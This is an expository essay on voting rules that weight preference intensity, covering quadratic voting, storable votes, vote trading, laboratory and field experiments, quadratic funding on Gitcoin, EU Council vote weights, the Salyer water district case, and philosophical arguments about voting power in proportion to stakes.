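Under quadratic voting, one person pays 100 for ten votes, but ten people who buy one vote each pay only 10 in total. Someone with strong preferences therefore gains by persuading or bribing others to buy votes for her. Georgescu and colleagues show that even opponents can profit from cooperating. Suppose five people plan to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, where negative numbers are votes against it. The total is 3. If they cancel opposing votes and cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the total is still 3, but their combined cost falls from 157 to 5, and nobody pays more.

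The person who planned to cast nine votes against the option now has a good reason to break the agreement and cast them. If the ballot is secret, the others can't catch her. Georgescu and colleagues also cite a 2017 analysis by Weyl, which found that a coalition has to be large relative to the electorate to ruin the efficiency of quadratic voting. They think a coalition as large as the square root of California's population is unlikely because coordination is difficult. But that is only about 6,000 people, and many unions and associations are larger, so secrecy is probably the better protection.

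The pivotal mechanism is easier to defeat. Two homeowners in the first town could each claim that the proposal would cost them 1,000. The other residents' values add up to 912, so either claim alone would block the proposal. Given the other's claim, neither homeowner changes the result, so neither pays. Drexl and Kleiner cite Bierbrauer and Hellwig, who argued in 2016 that only voting rules are both robust and safe from coalitions. Linked decisions are less vulnerable in theory. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the most any member of a coalition can gain per decision approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

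People can also swap votes directly. Anna might give Ben her vote on an issue she cares little about in return for his vote on one that matters to her. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, models such swaps among committee members who don't know one another's preferences. Both traders expect to gain, but a swap matters only if it changes a result by overriding simple majority rule. Jones finds that swaps usually lower the committee's total welfare, though some distributions of preferences are exceptions. Letting people move their own votes between issues therefore doesn't mean they should be free to trade votes with each other.

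### Who has more at stake overall

Budgets have a limit that matters a great deal when stakes are unequal. Suppose three residents use the ballot that Flanigan and colleagues designed:

| Resident | Stakes on two issues | Weights on two issues |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 and 10 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Ben | 1 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Carla | 10 and 1 | 0.995 and 0.0995 |

Carla's weights show that the first issue matters ten times as much to her as the second. But the ballots don't distinguish Anna from Ben, although she has ten times as much at stake. If Anna votes yes on both issues and three people with Ben's stakes vote no, she loses each vote by 2.12 to 0.71, even though on each issue she stands to gain 10 and the three of them together stand to lose 3.

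Choosing the issues carefully can help. Flanigan and colleagues suggest pairing a decision about public transit, which matters most to people without cars, with one about potholes, which matters most to drivers. In the first town, the city could put the housing proposal on the same ballot as a parking rule that doesn't affect renters. If homeowners each have 10 at stake on parking, they put only about a tenth of their voting power on housing, and the proposal passes by 10 votes to 9. If they each have only 5 at stake, they put about a fifth on housing, and the proposal fails by almost 18 votes to 10. To choose a suitable second issue, the city must already know roughly how much each group has at stake. Flanigan and colleagues add that a pair that balances two groups may not balance a third. Drivers who live next to a planned transit stop may have a lot at stake in both decisions, so an equal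 budget would give them too little influence.

Linking more decisions doesn't solve the problem either. Under Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule, the designer can give Anna a different budget from Ben's, but only if the designer knows that her values tend to be larger. If her stakes are ten times as high on every issue and only she knows it, her values don't meet the theorem's requirement that they be independent from one decision to the next. Quadratic voting with equal credits has the same limit. In a single yes-or-no decision, people have nothing else to spend their credits on, so everyone spends them all and the result is the same as under simple majority.

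Money does have other uses, so Anna would pay ten times as much as Ben to get her way, provided that a dollar is worth the same to both of them. Flanigan and colleagues object that poorer people may value money more and therefore buy fewer votes than their stakes would justify. If a dollar is worth ten times as much to a renter as to a homeowner, a renter in the first town buys only ten times as many votes as a homeowner, and acceptance wins by 100 to 90. If it is worth twelve times as much, acceptance loses by 83 to 90. Lalley and Weyl's theorem still holds in that case, but the outcome maximises total willingness to pay rather than total utility.

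Penalties have the same problem, which Kwiek includes in his model. Each voter has a private limit on how much of a penalty she would accept to get her way, and each unit of the penalty hurts some voters more than others. Her stake in the decision is her limit multiplied by how much each unit hurts her, but a designer can learn only the limit. Two members of a hiring committee might both be willing to sit through up to three more hours of voting to get the candidate they want. If one of them would miss her child's birthday by staying, the decision matters more to her, even though both would wait equally long.

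## Laboratory experiments and field trials of such ballots

The theorems about these ballots assume that voters calculate well. To use an extra vote best, a voter has to estimate how likely it is to change the current result and how likely it would be to change a later one. Few people can work that out, so the ballots are useful only if rough guesses are good enough.

Laboratory experiments can check whether a group chose the better option because the experimenter sets the values. The experimenter can tell a student that a proposal is worth 80 to her if it passes, pay her accordingly, and add up the values on each side. Adding the values assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which is more plausible for students earning small sums than for renters and homeowners.

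The experimenters usually report welfare as a share of the possible surplus over a coin toss:

surplus share = (welfare achieved − welfare from a coin toss) / (highest possible welfare − welfare from a coin toss)

A group scores 0% if it does no better than tossing a coin and 100% if the side with more at stake always wins.

### Saving votes in small committees

For *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) recruited 182 students at two Californian universities. The students formed groups of two, three or six and voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote per proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals. Before each vote, a computer drew every student's value for the proposal at random from the nonzero whole numbers between −100 and 100. After the last proposal, the students changed groups and started again,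 for 30 rounds in nearly every session.

The predicted surplus shares, if everyone used the best strategy against the others, were:

| Group size | Ordinary voting | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 37% | 53% |
| 3 | 86% | 80–86% | 81% |
| 6 | 81% | 87% | 86% |

The coin toss in this experiment applies only when the group disagrees. With two people, every disagreement is a tie, so ordinary voting does no better than the coin toss and storable votes could improve on it a lot. With three people, ordinary voting never produces a tie, and storable votes can make the group worse off. A student who has saved her bonus votes may outvote the other two on the last proposal even if she hardly cares about it. The range for groups of three reflects several possible equilibria. In one of them, everybody spreads their votes evenly and the result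 is the same as under ordinary voting.

The students' earnings closely matched these predictions, which accounted for more than 97% of the variation in surplus across sessions. Casella and colleagues also calculated what ordinary voting would have achieved with the same values. Storable votes did better by 38 percentage points in groups of two and by 4 in groups of six, but worse by 3 in groups of three.

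The students reached this result without following the predicted strategy. With two people and two proposals, the best strategy, whatever the other person does, is to use both bonus votes on the first proposal if it is worth more than 50 and otherwise save both. Most students split their votes instead. The median student started using one bonus vote at a value of about 37 and both at about 60 to 70. Students in groups of three and six had similar thresholds, although the best thresholds for those groups are different.

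But they did cast more votes when they had more at stake. In every two-proposal session, more than half of the students broke this pattern in fewer than 10% of their decisions. This was enough because a slightly wrong threshold barely lowers a student's expected payoff. Suppose a student uses her bonus votes on the first proposal when it is worth at least 40 to her, but the best threshold is 50. She makes a mistake only when the proposal is worth between 40 and 50. She expects the second to be worth about 50, so it hardly matters which of the two gets the votes. When Casella and colleagues replaced the students' choices with random ones, payoffs fell in every treatment.

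### A permanent minority

In those groups, anyone could be in the majority on one proposal and the minority on the next. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, studied a minority that always loses under ordinary voting. Most of their 167 students voted in committees of five, in which two members favored every proposal and three opposed them all. Everyone had two bonus votes to use over two proposals, and the value each person placed on a proposal was between 1 and 100.

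In some sessions, each member drew a separate value. In others, all members of the same side had the same value, so they agreed on which proposal mattered more:

| | Separate values | Shared values |
|---|---|---|
| Minority victories, predicted | 19% | 25% |
| Minority victories, observed | about 15% | 22–26% |
| Minority member's payoff as a share of a majority member's, predicted | 26% | 38.5% |
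| Same, observed | 16–20% | 32–44% |
| Surplus share compared with ordinary voting, predicted | −9 points | +7 points |
| Same, observed | −10 points | +2 points |

The surplus figures for separate values include one session with nine-member committees, where the four-member minority won about 23% of the time.

Shared values help the minority because its members then put their votes on the same proposal. They also make a minority victory better for total welfare more often, 33% of the time compared with 22.5% when values are separate. With separate values, high and low draws partly cancel out, so the three opponents usually have more at stake in total than the two supporters. In that case, storable votes therefore gave the minority a few victories but somewhat reduced total welfare.

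Members of the minority used their bonus votes more carefully than members of the majority, who often split them. This may be because mistakes reduce a minority member's expected payoff more. A minority member who always splits her votes loses 15% of that payoff with separate values and 50% with shared ones, while a majority member loses only 4% or 8%.

The gain of 2 points with shared values fell short of the predicted 7 mainly because of sessions in which one student cast all the votes for a side. Having a single voter per side should have made coordination easy, but in one session 7 of the 16 students voted almost at random. Casella and colleagues speculate that these students had too many options, since they could cast from two to six votes for the minority or three to nine for the majority.

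Both sides drew their values from the same range, which Casella and colleagues chose partly to avoid taking a stance on whose preferences are stronger. The experiment therefore tests whether a minority can win on the proposals it cares about most. In theory, equal vote budgets work badly when some voters have more at stake than others on every proposal, but the experiment does not include that case.

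### Exaggeration with and without a budget

In these experiments a student always had to give up a vote to make a strong claim. Engelmann and Grimm (2012), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, also tested what happens when people can make strong claims without giving anything up. Participants played a simple voting game with randomly matched partners, and each privately knew how much they cared about the result. They overwhelmingly exaggerated how much they cared, which was their best strategy whatever the others did.

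Engelmann and Grimm then linked the decisions by giving people a fixed budget of reports, as Jackson and Sonnenschein had proposed. An earlier version of their paper, *Overcoming Incentive Constraints?* (2006), reports that this captured nearly all the achievable efficiency gains. Similar participants playing the same game thus made much better decisions once they had to ration their strong claims. In 2010, Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer ran a related experiment in which each person had a single budget of votes to spread across several issues. *One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016) reports that this also improved efficiency, as theory predicts.

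### Buying votes

Goeree and Zhang compared majority voting with a form of quadratic voting in groups of three and eleven. Participants were either "moderates" with low values or "extremists" with high ones, and both types were equally likely to prefer either option. Participants paid the usual quadratic price for votes, and each received the average of what the others paid. Everyone used both methods for 20 periods, and each group then chose one for another 20.

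In that second part, the groups lost the following shares of the possible welfare:

| Group size | Majority voting | Buying votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 7% |
| 11 | 28% | 13% |

The losses under majority voting were as predicted, because only 0.7% of votes were for the wrong option. Vote purchases fitted the theory less well. Extremists bought about as many votes as predicted, but moderates bought too many, so the totals understated how much more the extremists cared. Goeree and Zhang can explain most of this with a model in which people make some random errors and overestimate their chance of changing the result.

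How much majority voting loses depends on the values that the experimenters choose. Goeree and Zhang show that if people's values are independent and neither option has an advantage, its surplus share in a large electorate is

average intensity / √(average of squared intensity)

If everyone cares equally, this is 100%. If nine people in ten have an intensity of 1 and the tenth has an intensity of 10, it falls to 58%. A loss of 28% in a group of eleven is therefore evidence about groups in which a few people care much more than the rest, and a real committee might lose much less by giving every vote equal weight.

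Given the choice, 18 of the 20 groups of eleven adopted the market for votes. The moderates had most to gain from it, because the refunds passed some of the extremists' money to them. However, *Flip a coin or vote?*, another experiment on decision rules, found that the theoretically optimal rule was less robust than simple majority voting, and that people's unwillingness to take part often hindered more efficient rules. People were more willing to take part when the less efficient rule was risky.

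Results also depend on how votes are priced. Goeree and Zhang describe experiments by Casella and co-authors in which people could trade votes in an ordinary market, where ten votes cost ten times as much as one. Theory predicts that one person will end up deciding for everyone and that welfare will be lower than under majority voting, and the experiments confirmed this.

### Four California propositions

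Researchers assign participants' values in laboratory experiments, but not in field trials. Asking people how much they care brings back the incentive to exaggerate, and their votes can't serve as the measure because the study is meant to test whether votes reflect how much people care. A field study therefore needs some other measure of intensity.

For *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2022), Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through an online job site in May 2016 and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. Respondents said how they would vote on each one and divided 100 points among the four according to importance. Casella and Sanchez treated the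 points a respondent gave each proposition as the respondent's utility from winning that vote.

The fixed total kept people from calling everything important, but nothing rewarded them for being honest. Casella and Sanchez considered paying people a bonus for winning on propositions to which they had given many points. They rejected the idea because people would have moved their points to propositions they were sure to win.

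The fixed total also gives everyone the same overall stake, matching the equal voting power the ballots give them. The study therefore cannot measure how much welfare is lost when some people have more at stake on every issue.

After assigning points, respondents cast their ballots. One group, 306 people after Casella and Sanchez removed unusable answers, had a regular vote on each proposition and one bonus vote. The other group, of 313, used a simplified quadratic ballot. They could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. The squared weights add up to between 4 and 4.5 in every case, which is roughly a fixed quadratic budget. To encourage respondents to take the choice seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

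Three quarters of the first group used the bonus vote on the proposition they had given the most points. In the second group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although it was the best choice for only 24%, and fewer than 10% voted on all four propositions. As in the laboratory, people generally put more voting power where they cared more but didn't calculate the best amount. But the students in pairs split bonus votes they should have kept together, while the Californians concentrated their votes too much.

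Neither ballot changed the result on any proposition. The only chance to do so came in the group with bonus votes, which rejected the immigration proposition by 129 votes to 125 even though its supporters had given it more points in total than its opponents. The bonus votes should have reversed the result, but they widened the margin to 181–170. Of the 23 people who ranked immigration first but used their bonus vote elsewhere, 16 were supporters. Of the 20 who ranked another proposition first but used their bonus vote on immigration, 14 were opponents. Casella and Sanchez think this could be chance, since so few people were involved.

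This failure made little difference. If the proposition had passed, the people who voted on it would have been better off by an average of about 3 points out of 100.

### How often results would change

Because a single vote by 300 people shows little about how often a ballot would change results, Casella and Sanchez simulated more elections from the same data. They drew 306 people at random, with replacement, from the first group, keeping each person's opinions, points and votes together. They counted the results of the four propositions with and without the bonus votes and compared the winners' points. They repeated this 10,000 times, and did the same for the quadratic ballot with 313 people.

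They also pooled the two groups, which makes the ballots easier to compare. Nobody had used both ballots, so they simulated how people would vote. The pooled figures below are averages over three assumptions: that people behave as a statistical model fitted to the survey predicts, that they choose optimally, and that they choose optimally half the time and at random otherwise.

| | Bonus vote, own group | Quadratic, own group | Bonus vote, pooled | Quadratic, pooled |
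|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections with at least one changed result | 35% | 35% | 18% | 34% |
| Share of these in which total points fell | 28% | 36% | 14% | 13% |
| Surplus share, majority voting | 72% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Surplus share, new ballot | 80% | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Both ballots improved on majority voting on average, but the gains were small because majority voting already did well. In the laboratory, too, storable votes added only 4 points in groups of six, where ordinary voting already achieved about 80%. Casella and Sanchez add that the differences in average surplus are not statistically significant. In a fair number of the elections that a minority won, the minority should have lost.

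In the pooled data, the quadratic ballot changed results almost twice as often as the bonus vote. Most of the additional changes brought a small gain, so the quadratic ballot's advantage came from frequent small corrections. In a further simulation that supports this, Casella and Sanchez added one regular vote per proposition to the quadratic ballot. The share of elections with a changed result fell from 30% to 19% on average, but the surplus share stayed at about 98%, so more than a third of the changes had made almost no difference to welfare overall.

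These percentages apply to electorates of about 300 people. With so few voters, the random draw alone can decide whether a close proposition passes. If millions of Californians voted and their preferences were independent, as the simulation assumes, the totals would hardly vary from one draw to the next. Each type of ballot would then change the result on a given proposition nearly always or nearly never.

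The respondents were not typical of the state either. Both groups favored a public vote on infrastructure bonds, which California's voters rejected that November.

The study also could not have found many large corrections. Casella and Sanchez first tried ten propositions on a smaller sample and kept four whose results were unlikely to be landslides. This made sense for a test with a few hundred people, but it left out cases like the housing referendum, where a tenth of the voters have far more at stake than everyone else. The storable votes experiments left out such cases too, because they drew everyone's values evenly from the same range. Students in groups of two still gained a lot, and often, because any disagreement between two people is a tie, which ordinary voting breaks at random.

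### Surveys, caucuses and city budgets

Quadratic ballots have had some use outside research on welfare. Unlike rating scales, they don't let people call every issue very important. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) cites surveys by Quarfoot and co-authors and by Cheng and co-authors as evidence that these ballots measure people's preferences more accurately. Nobody can observe the preferences directly, so "more accurately" has to mean that the answers agree better with some other sign of what people want. The ballots also take more explaining. According to Casella and Sanchez, the 2017 survey by Quarfoot and co-authors relied on proprietary software and a training video.

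In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used a quadratic ballot to set priorities among spending bills. Legislators know a lot about the bills and are affected by the result, so this is a more realistic setting than an online survey. But such a vote produces only a ranking. Testing whether that ranking was better than an ordinary vote's would require a separate measure of how much each bill was worth to each member.

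In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues added cumulative and quadratic ballots to an online platform that several cities use for such votes (*Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, 2023). On a cumulative ballot, people divide a fixed number of points among the projects, and each point counts the same no matter how many a person gives to one project.

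Wellings and colleagues tested the cumulative ballot against a ranked one with students at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. They invited 90, and 27 responded. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students rated how well they could express their preferences at 7.63 with the cumulative ballot and 6.06 with the ranked one. Wellings and colleagues call the difference significant, but its p-value of 0.15 doesn't meet the usual standard. Three quarters of the students preferred the cumulative ballot. But when asked to choose in general between a complex, accurate method and a simple, less accurate one, they leaned towards the simple one.

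Most of the students also wanted a display of how many points they had used and had left. Wellings and colleagues expect their findings to apply to quadratic ballots with some additional explanation. That is uncertain, because the hardest part of a quadratic ballot to understand is that each additional vote for an option uses more points than the last, and the students never had to work with this rule.

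### Donors who act together

The largest sums have passed through Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods. It used quadratic funding, a relative of quadratic voting in which people donate to projects and a pool of money from sponsors tops up the donations. The formula takes the square root of each donation to a project, adds up the roots and squares the total:

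funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Suppose two projects each collect $100. One has four donors who give $25 each, and the other has 100 donors who give $1 each. The formula gives the first project (4 × 5)² = $400 and the second (100 × 1)² = $10,000. After subtracting the donations, the top-ups are $300 and $9,900. Gitcoin scales the top-ups to fit the pool, which is usually between $50,000 and $200,000, so the second project would get 97% of the money divided between the two. (Most funding rounds cap the share that one project can take.)

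In theory, the formula produces the best level of funding if all donors consider only their own benefit. A hundred donations of $1 from different people then indicate that a hundred people benefit. Miller and colleagues prove that the formula gives a project too much if some people also donate for the sake of others. In their example, two people benefit from one project and one person benefits from another, so the first project should get more. But the second project's only beneficiary has many friends who donate to help her, and as their number grows, her project takes the entire pool.

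Secrecy helps against collusion under quadratic voting, but it would not prevent this, because the friends want the project to get the money and have no wish to defect. They may not even think of themselves as coordinating.

To learn whether this happened in practice, Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds on Gitcoin. Six complained that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects, and three of them called this unfair. One described projects that had many friends in the blockchain world and whose supporters donated round after round. But the managers also gave the simpler explanation that donors had no time to read all the descriptions and gave to projects they had heard of. The interviews can't separate the two explanations, and a project's popularity may also reflect good work.

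Miller and colleagues designed connection-oriented quadratic funding to replace the original quadratic funding formula. Over about a year and a half, Gitcoin used it in 89% of its funding rounds to distribute just over $4 million. The managers generally thought it was fairer. In simulations, it produced higher welfare than the original formula when donors cared about one another, but the results depend on assumptions about how much each donor benefits. One can't tell from real donations whether someone gave $1 because she uses the software or because her friend wrote it.

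## Unequal votes in existing institutions and in public opinion

Most ballots in these trials gave everyone an equal budget, which cannot help people who have more at stake on every issue. Some institutions instead give certain voters more votes. Somebody then has to estimate the stakes before the vote, and the people with fewer votes have to accept the result.

### Councils of states

In the Council of the European Union, one minister votes on behalf of each country, and the countries' populations range from about half a million to more than 80 million. A minister's vote doesn't show how many of the country's citizens agree with it. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, work out how many votes each country should have to maximize the total utility of a union's citizens. They consider a choice between a change and the status quo, and assume that preferences in one country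 are independent of those in another.

The best weight for a country's vote is the net amount that its citizens gain, on average, when their minister's side wins. Suppose the citizens of a country of 10 million all have the same amount at stake, and 62% of them favour a change. The 38% who oppose it cancel out an equal number of supporters, which leaves a net gain for 24%, or 2.4 million people. If the country's majorities are usually about this wide, its weight should be 2.4 million. A country of 3 million whose citizens always agreed should have a higher weight, because all 3 million would gain whenever their minister's side won. This is the weighted majority rule for a yes-or-no decision, applied to countries instead of people.

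A country's weight therefore depends on both its population and how much its citizens agree. To model agreement, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of equal size, such as farmers or union members. Members of a block always agree, and each block is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the others. The general formula gives more weight to a country whose citizens care more, but in the block model everyone has the same stake. Barberà and Jackson defend this simplification on grounds of practicality and equal treatment.

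If every country has the same number of blocks, a large country is a scaled-up version of a small one. Its majorities are equally wide in percentage terms, so its weight should be proportional to its population. If all blocks have the same number of people instead, a large country has more of them, and more of them cancel out. With N blocks, the average gap between the two sides is about

√(2N/π)

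blocks when N is large. A country with four times the population should then have only twice the weight. With blocks of a million people, Germany has 83 blocks but an average gap of only 7.3, so it should have 7.3 times the weight of a country with a single block.

A tiny union shows how proportional weights can go wrong. Two countries have one citizen each and the third has three. Everyone gains 1 from the result she wants and loses 1 from the other, and each is equally likely to want either, independently of the rest:

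| Rule | Expected total utility |
|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to population | 1.5 |
| One vote per country | 1.75 |
| All five citizens vote directly | 1.875 |

Suppose two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. If weights are proportional to population, the third country decides everything, and two of its citizens can impose a result that the other three people oppose. The weights that maximise total utility are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the third, which amounts to one vote per country. But if the third country had seven citizens, its weight would be about 2.2, and it would decide every vote alone. The small countries would have no influence, and their citizens would get their way only half the time.

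Under the Nice Treaty of 2000, the Council's voting weights rose more slowly than population. Barberà and Jackson find that weights from the model with blocks of a million people account for 96% of the variation in the treaty's weights, while weights proportional to population account for 81%. A draft EU Constitution of 2003 proposed proportional weights. Each scheme is about right under a different version of the model. Barberà and Jackson think the truth probably lies in between, since Malta surely has more than one block but fewer than Germany. The close fit doesn't mean governments were trying to estimate stakes when they negotiated the treaty.

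The share of the weighted vote needed to pass a change should be set separately, using the same formula as for voters who look alike in advance. It depends on how losses compare with gains. The Nice Treaty's threshold of 73.9% is right if opponents of a change lose nearly three times as much as supporters gain, and the draft Constitution's 65% is right if they lose 1.86 times as much.

The Council no longer uses the Nice weights. Since November 2014, under the Lisbon Treaty, a qualified majority has required at least 55% of the member states, and no fewer than 15, which together have at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four members. The test based on the number of states gives each country one vote, and the population test weights countries in proportion to their populations.

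The choice of formula may matter less than the arguments over it suggest. Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, studies unions of many countries in which proportional weights are best. He counts welfare as the number of people who get their way minus the number who don't. Any other set of weights then achieves this share of the highest expected welfare that weights can produce:

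share = Σ(population × weight) / √(Σ population² × Σ weight²)

If half of the countries have four times the population of the others, square-root weights achieve 97.6% and equal weights 85.7%.

### Votes by the value of land

Unlike the Council, which weights votes by population, the water district in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973) weighted them by the value of land. The district stored and distributed water for 193,000 acres of farmland in California. Only landowners could elect its board, wherever they lived, and each had one vote per $100 of assessed land value. The largest landowner, the J.G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes. Almost none of the district's 77 residents, who included 18 children, could vote. Most of them worked for one of the four companies that farmed 85% of the land.

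Since 1964 the court had required equal votes in elections for state legislatures, and it had extended the rule to counties and some school districts. But it had left open whether the rule applied to special-purpose bodies that affect some people much more than others. Six of the nine judges decided that the water district was an exception. It ran no schools, roads or police, and it charged landowners for its projects in proportion to the benefits they received. For one project costing about $2.5 million, Boswell had to pay $817,685, while three small owners with one vote each had to pay $46 between them. Boswell therefore paid about $22 per vote and the small owners about $15, so votes were roughly proportional to costs.

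The majority accepted that the district's decisions might affect residents. But they argued that the district's costs would also raise food prices, and nobody thought that shoppers in distant cities should vote. They added that landowners probably would not have let the district put liens on their land unless they controlled the district. Tenant farmers had interests much like those of owners, but if they could vote, a large owner might create short leases for loyal employees to gain extra votes. A tenant who wanted a vote could negotiate for the landlord's vote when signing the lease. The judges asked only whether California had a rational basis for these rules, which is a much weaker test than whether the rules led to good decisions.

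Justice Douglas, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, objected that the district also dealt with floods, including one in 1969 that covered 88,000 of its acres. By his account, the board voted 6–4 to shelve a motion to divert the water to the Buena Vista basin because Boswell leased farmland there. One of the plaintiffs, a resident with no farmland and no vote, had a home 15½ feet below the water level at the flood's crest. Boswell had enough votes to choose a majority of the board, and the district had not held an election since 1947. Douglas wanted all residents to have a vote, all votes to be equal, and corporations to have no vote.

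Land value was a reasonable measure of who would pay for a canal, but it left out the homes and jobs that residents could lose in a flood. Boswell may have had more at stake than anyone else even in 1969, but the rules gave the residents no weight at all. One safeguard limited the power of large owners by requiring a majority of voters as well as a majority of votes for a new project, much as a proposal in the EU Council must pass two tests. The 189 smallest owners held only 2.34% of the land, but about 190 owners made up a majority and could block a project. The safeguard did not apply to board elections or to the board's decisions about floods.

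### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They define a stake as the decision's effect on a person's interests, understood as human flourishing rather than money, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give someone a stake in it. One person, one vote is the special case in which stakes are equal, which they think is roughly true of national elections.

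In their view, most societies already roughly follow the principle. Only a town's residents vote on its local matters. A person alone may decide what she believes, because only she has a stake in that decision. If democracy simply meant equal power, they point out, everyone in the world would need a vote in every important election.

Many people defend equal votes as a sign of equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that when stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who are hardly affected overrule people with a great deal to lose. They also argue that people have more control over their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that affect them most. Finally, they argue that weighting votes by stakes lets the side with more at stake win, as long as people vote in their own interest.

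Stakes in this argument need not be differences in utility. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow weights that give priority to people who are worse off. Consider again a proposal that raises ten rich residents from a utility of 500 to 600 and lowers ninety poor ones from 10 to 9. Taking the logarithm of each person's utility is one way to give priority to the poor:

| How officials measure a stake | Each rich resident | Each poor resident | Weighted vote |
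|---|---|---|---|
| Change in utility | 100 | 1 | 1,000 to 90 in favour |
| Change in the logarithm of utility | 0.18 | 0.11 | 9.5 to 1.8 against |

Both methods give people votes in proportion to their stakes, but they lead to opposite results.

### Who measures the stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote can still be needed even if officials can measure stakes, because officials may know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This argument is less convincing in the housing referendum, where anyone can guess how renters and homeowners will vote, so whoever estimates the stakes effectively decides the result.

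Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention that when only property owners could vote, part of the justification was that political decisions concerned only taxpayers. They take this as a precedent for linking votes to wealth, perhaps this time in favour of the poor. But it also shows how easily a ruling group can define stakes to suit itself.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that votes should be proportional to how much a decision affects each person. But they object to basing the weights on a theory of justice. People disagree about justice and should be able to settle those disagreements by voting. If officials base the weights on one theory, they settle part of the question before anyone votes. Extra votes for badly off people may also fail to produce the results that are just under that theory, because those people may not believe in it.

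Angell and Huseby's other objection is less persuasive. They compare a person whose life plans depend on a decision with someone it barely affects but who is slightly worse off than justice requires. They read Brighouse and Fleurbaey as giving the second person more votes. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula is based on how much difference the decision makes to each person, so someone it barely affects would normally get a small weight, however badly off she is.

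Angell and Huseby would instead consider how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how important those interests are to her and how large the effects are. They admit that officials might find this information very hard to collect, and that collecting it might invade people's privacy. Rich people could also get more votes because they have more property and investments at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that others have interests at stake too, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. They insist that their way of assessing stakes is not a theory of distributive justice, but voters could disagree about it just as much as they would about such a theory.

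Giving everyone an equal budget of voting power would avoid the need to measure stakes. Goodin and Tanasoca proposed this in 2014 as the right way to reconcile unequal interests with democratic equality. They favor ignoring differences in overall stakes, as such budgets do, because they don't want people with more interests to have more power overall.

### Equal standing and rights

Even if officials could measure stakes perfectly, unequal votes might express unequal standing. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* (Bengtson 2020) discusses this objection as made by the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, who believe justice requires people to relate to one another as equals. If one citizen's vote counts twice as much as another's, she seems to have power over him. Kolodny concludes that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say.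 Li reaches a similar conclusion from people's interest in being equal authors of the community they live in.

Bengtson replies that the reason for giving people unequal votes matters. Giving white people more votes because they are white would be wrong, but he argues that people can still relate as equals when votes depend on stakes. He thinks unequal votes are sometimes more just than equal ones.

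The reply is convincing when different people have the larger stake at different times. A renter who has ten votes on rents and one on parking need not consider herself superior to a homeowner who has the reverse. The reply is weaker if the same people always have more votes, as in the water district, where one company controlled the board for decades. *Having enough of a say*, by Bengtson and Nielsen, considers the standard that everyone should have enough of a say in political matters, which is less demanding than equality. The water district failed this standard too, because its residents had no say in elections to the board.

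Rights might protect minorities better than extra votes would. A minority with large stakes can still lose a weighted vote if enough people oppose it. If a city has ten renters with 100 points at stake each and 1,001 homeowners with 1 point each, the homeowners win by 1,001 to 1,000. A legal limit on rent increases would protect the renters no matter how many homeowners there were, and officials would not have to calculate anyone's stake. But a right can also protect a minor interest while doing great harm to others, and a legislature or court has to decide which rights people have.

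Brighouse and Fleurbaey see no conflict here, because they derive rights from the same principle as votes. If a decision affects only one person, she should have all the power over it. When it also affects others, as a decision about new housing does, her right has limits. Someone who thinks people should never lose their homes because of a vote will find this protection too weak. Angell and Huseby are closer to that view, since they think some individual rights should not be subject to any vote.

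### What people think when a minority has more at stake

In *When should the majority rule?*, Bor, Mazepus and colleagues had 690 people in five countries read about groups of friends or coworkers who could not agree. Each participant decided whether the group should vote, seek consensus, let a leader decide or leave the matter to chance.

In one version of the stories, a minority had more at stake. Seven people wanted to eat at a sushi restaurant, but the other three were allergic to fish. Seven people on a boat trip wanted to go to the beach, but the other three sunburned easily and preferred a waterfall. Seven investors in a software company wanted to divide the profits equally, but the other three had done all the work and wanted a larger share. In the control version, some people preferred each option, with no numbers or reasons given.

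With a vulnerable minority in the story, the share of choices in favour of voting fell from 54% to 23%, and the share in favour of consensus rose from 25% to 51%. The shift occurred in every country:

| Country | Chose voting in the control version | Change in voting (points) | Change in consensus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 44% | −26 | +27 |
| India | 49% | −26 | +22 |
| United States | 57% | −31 | +18 |
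| Hungary | 58% | −32 | +27 |
| Denmark | 65% | −38 | +33 |

People in very different political systems evidently see the problem with majority rule when they read about allergies and sushi. This matters because voters may not accept the results of a procedure they consider unfair. However, the participants were mostly younger, richer and more left-wing than average for their countries, so the percentages do not describe national opinion.

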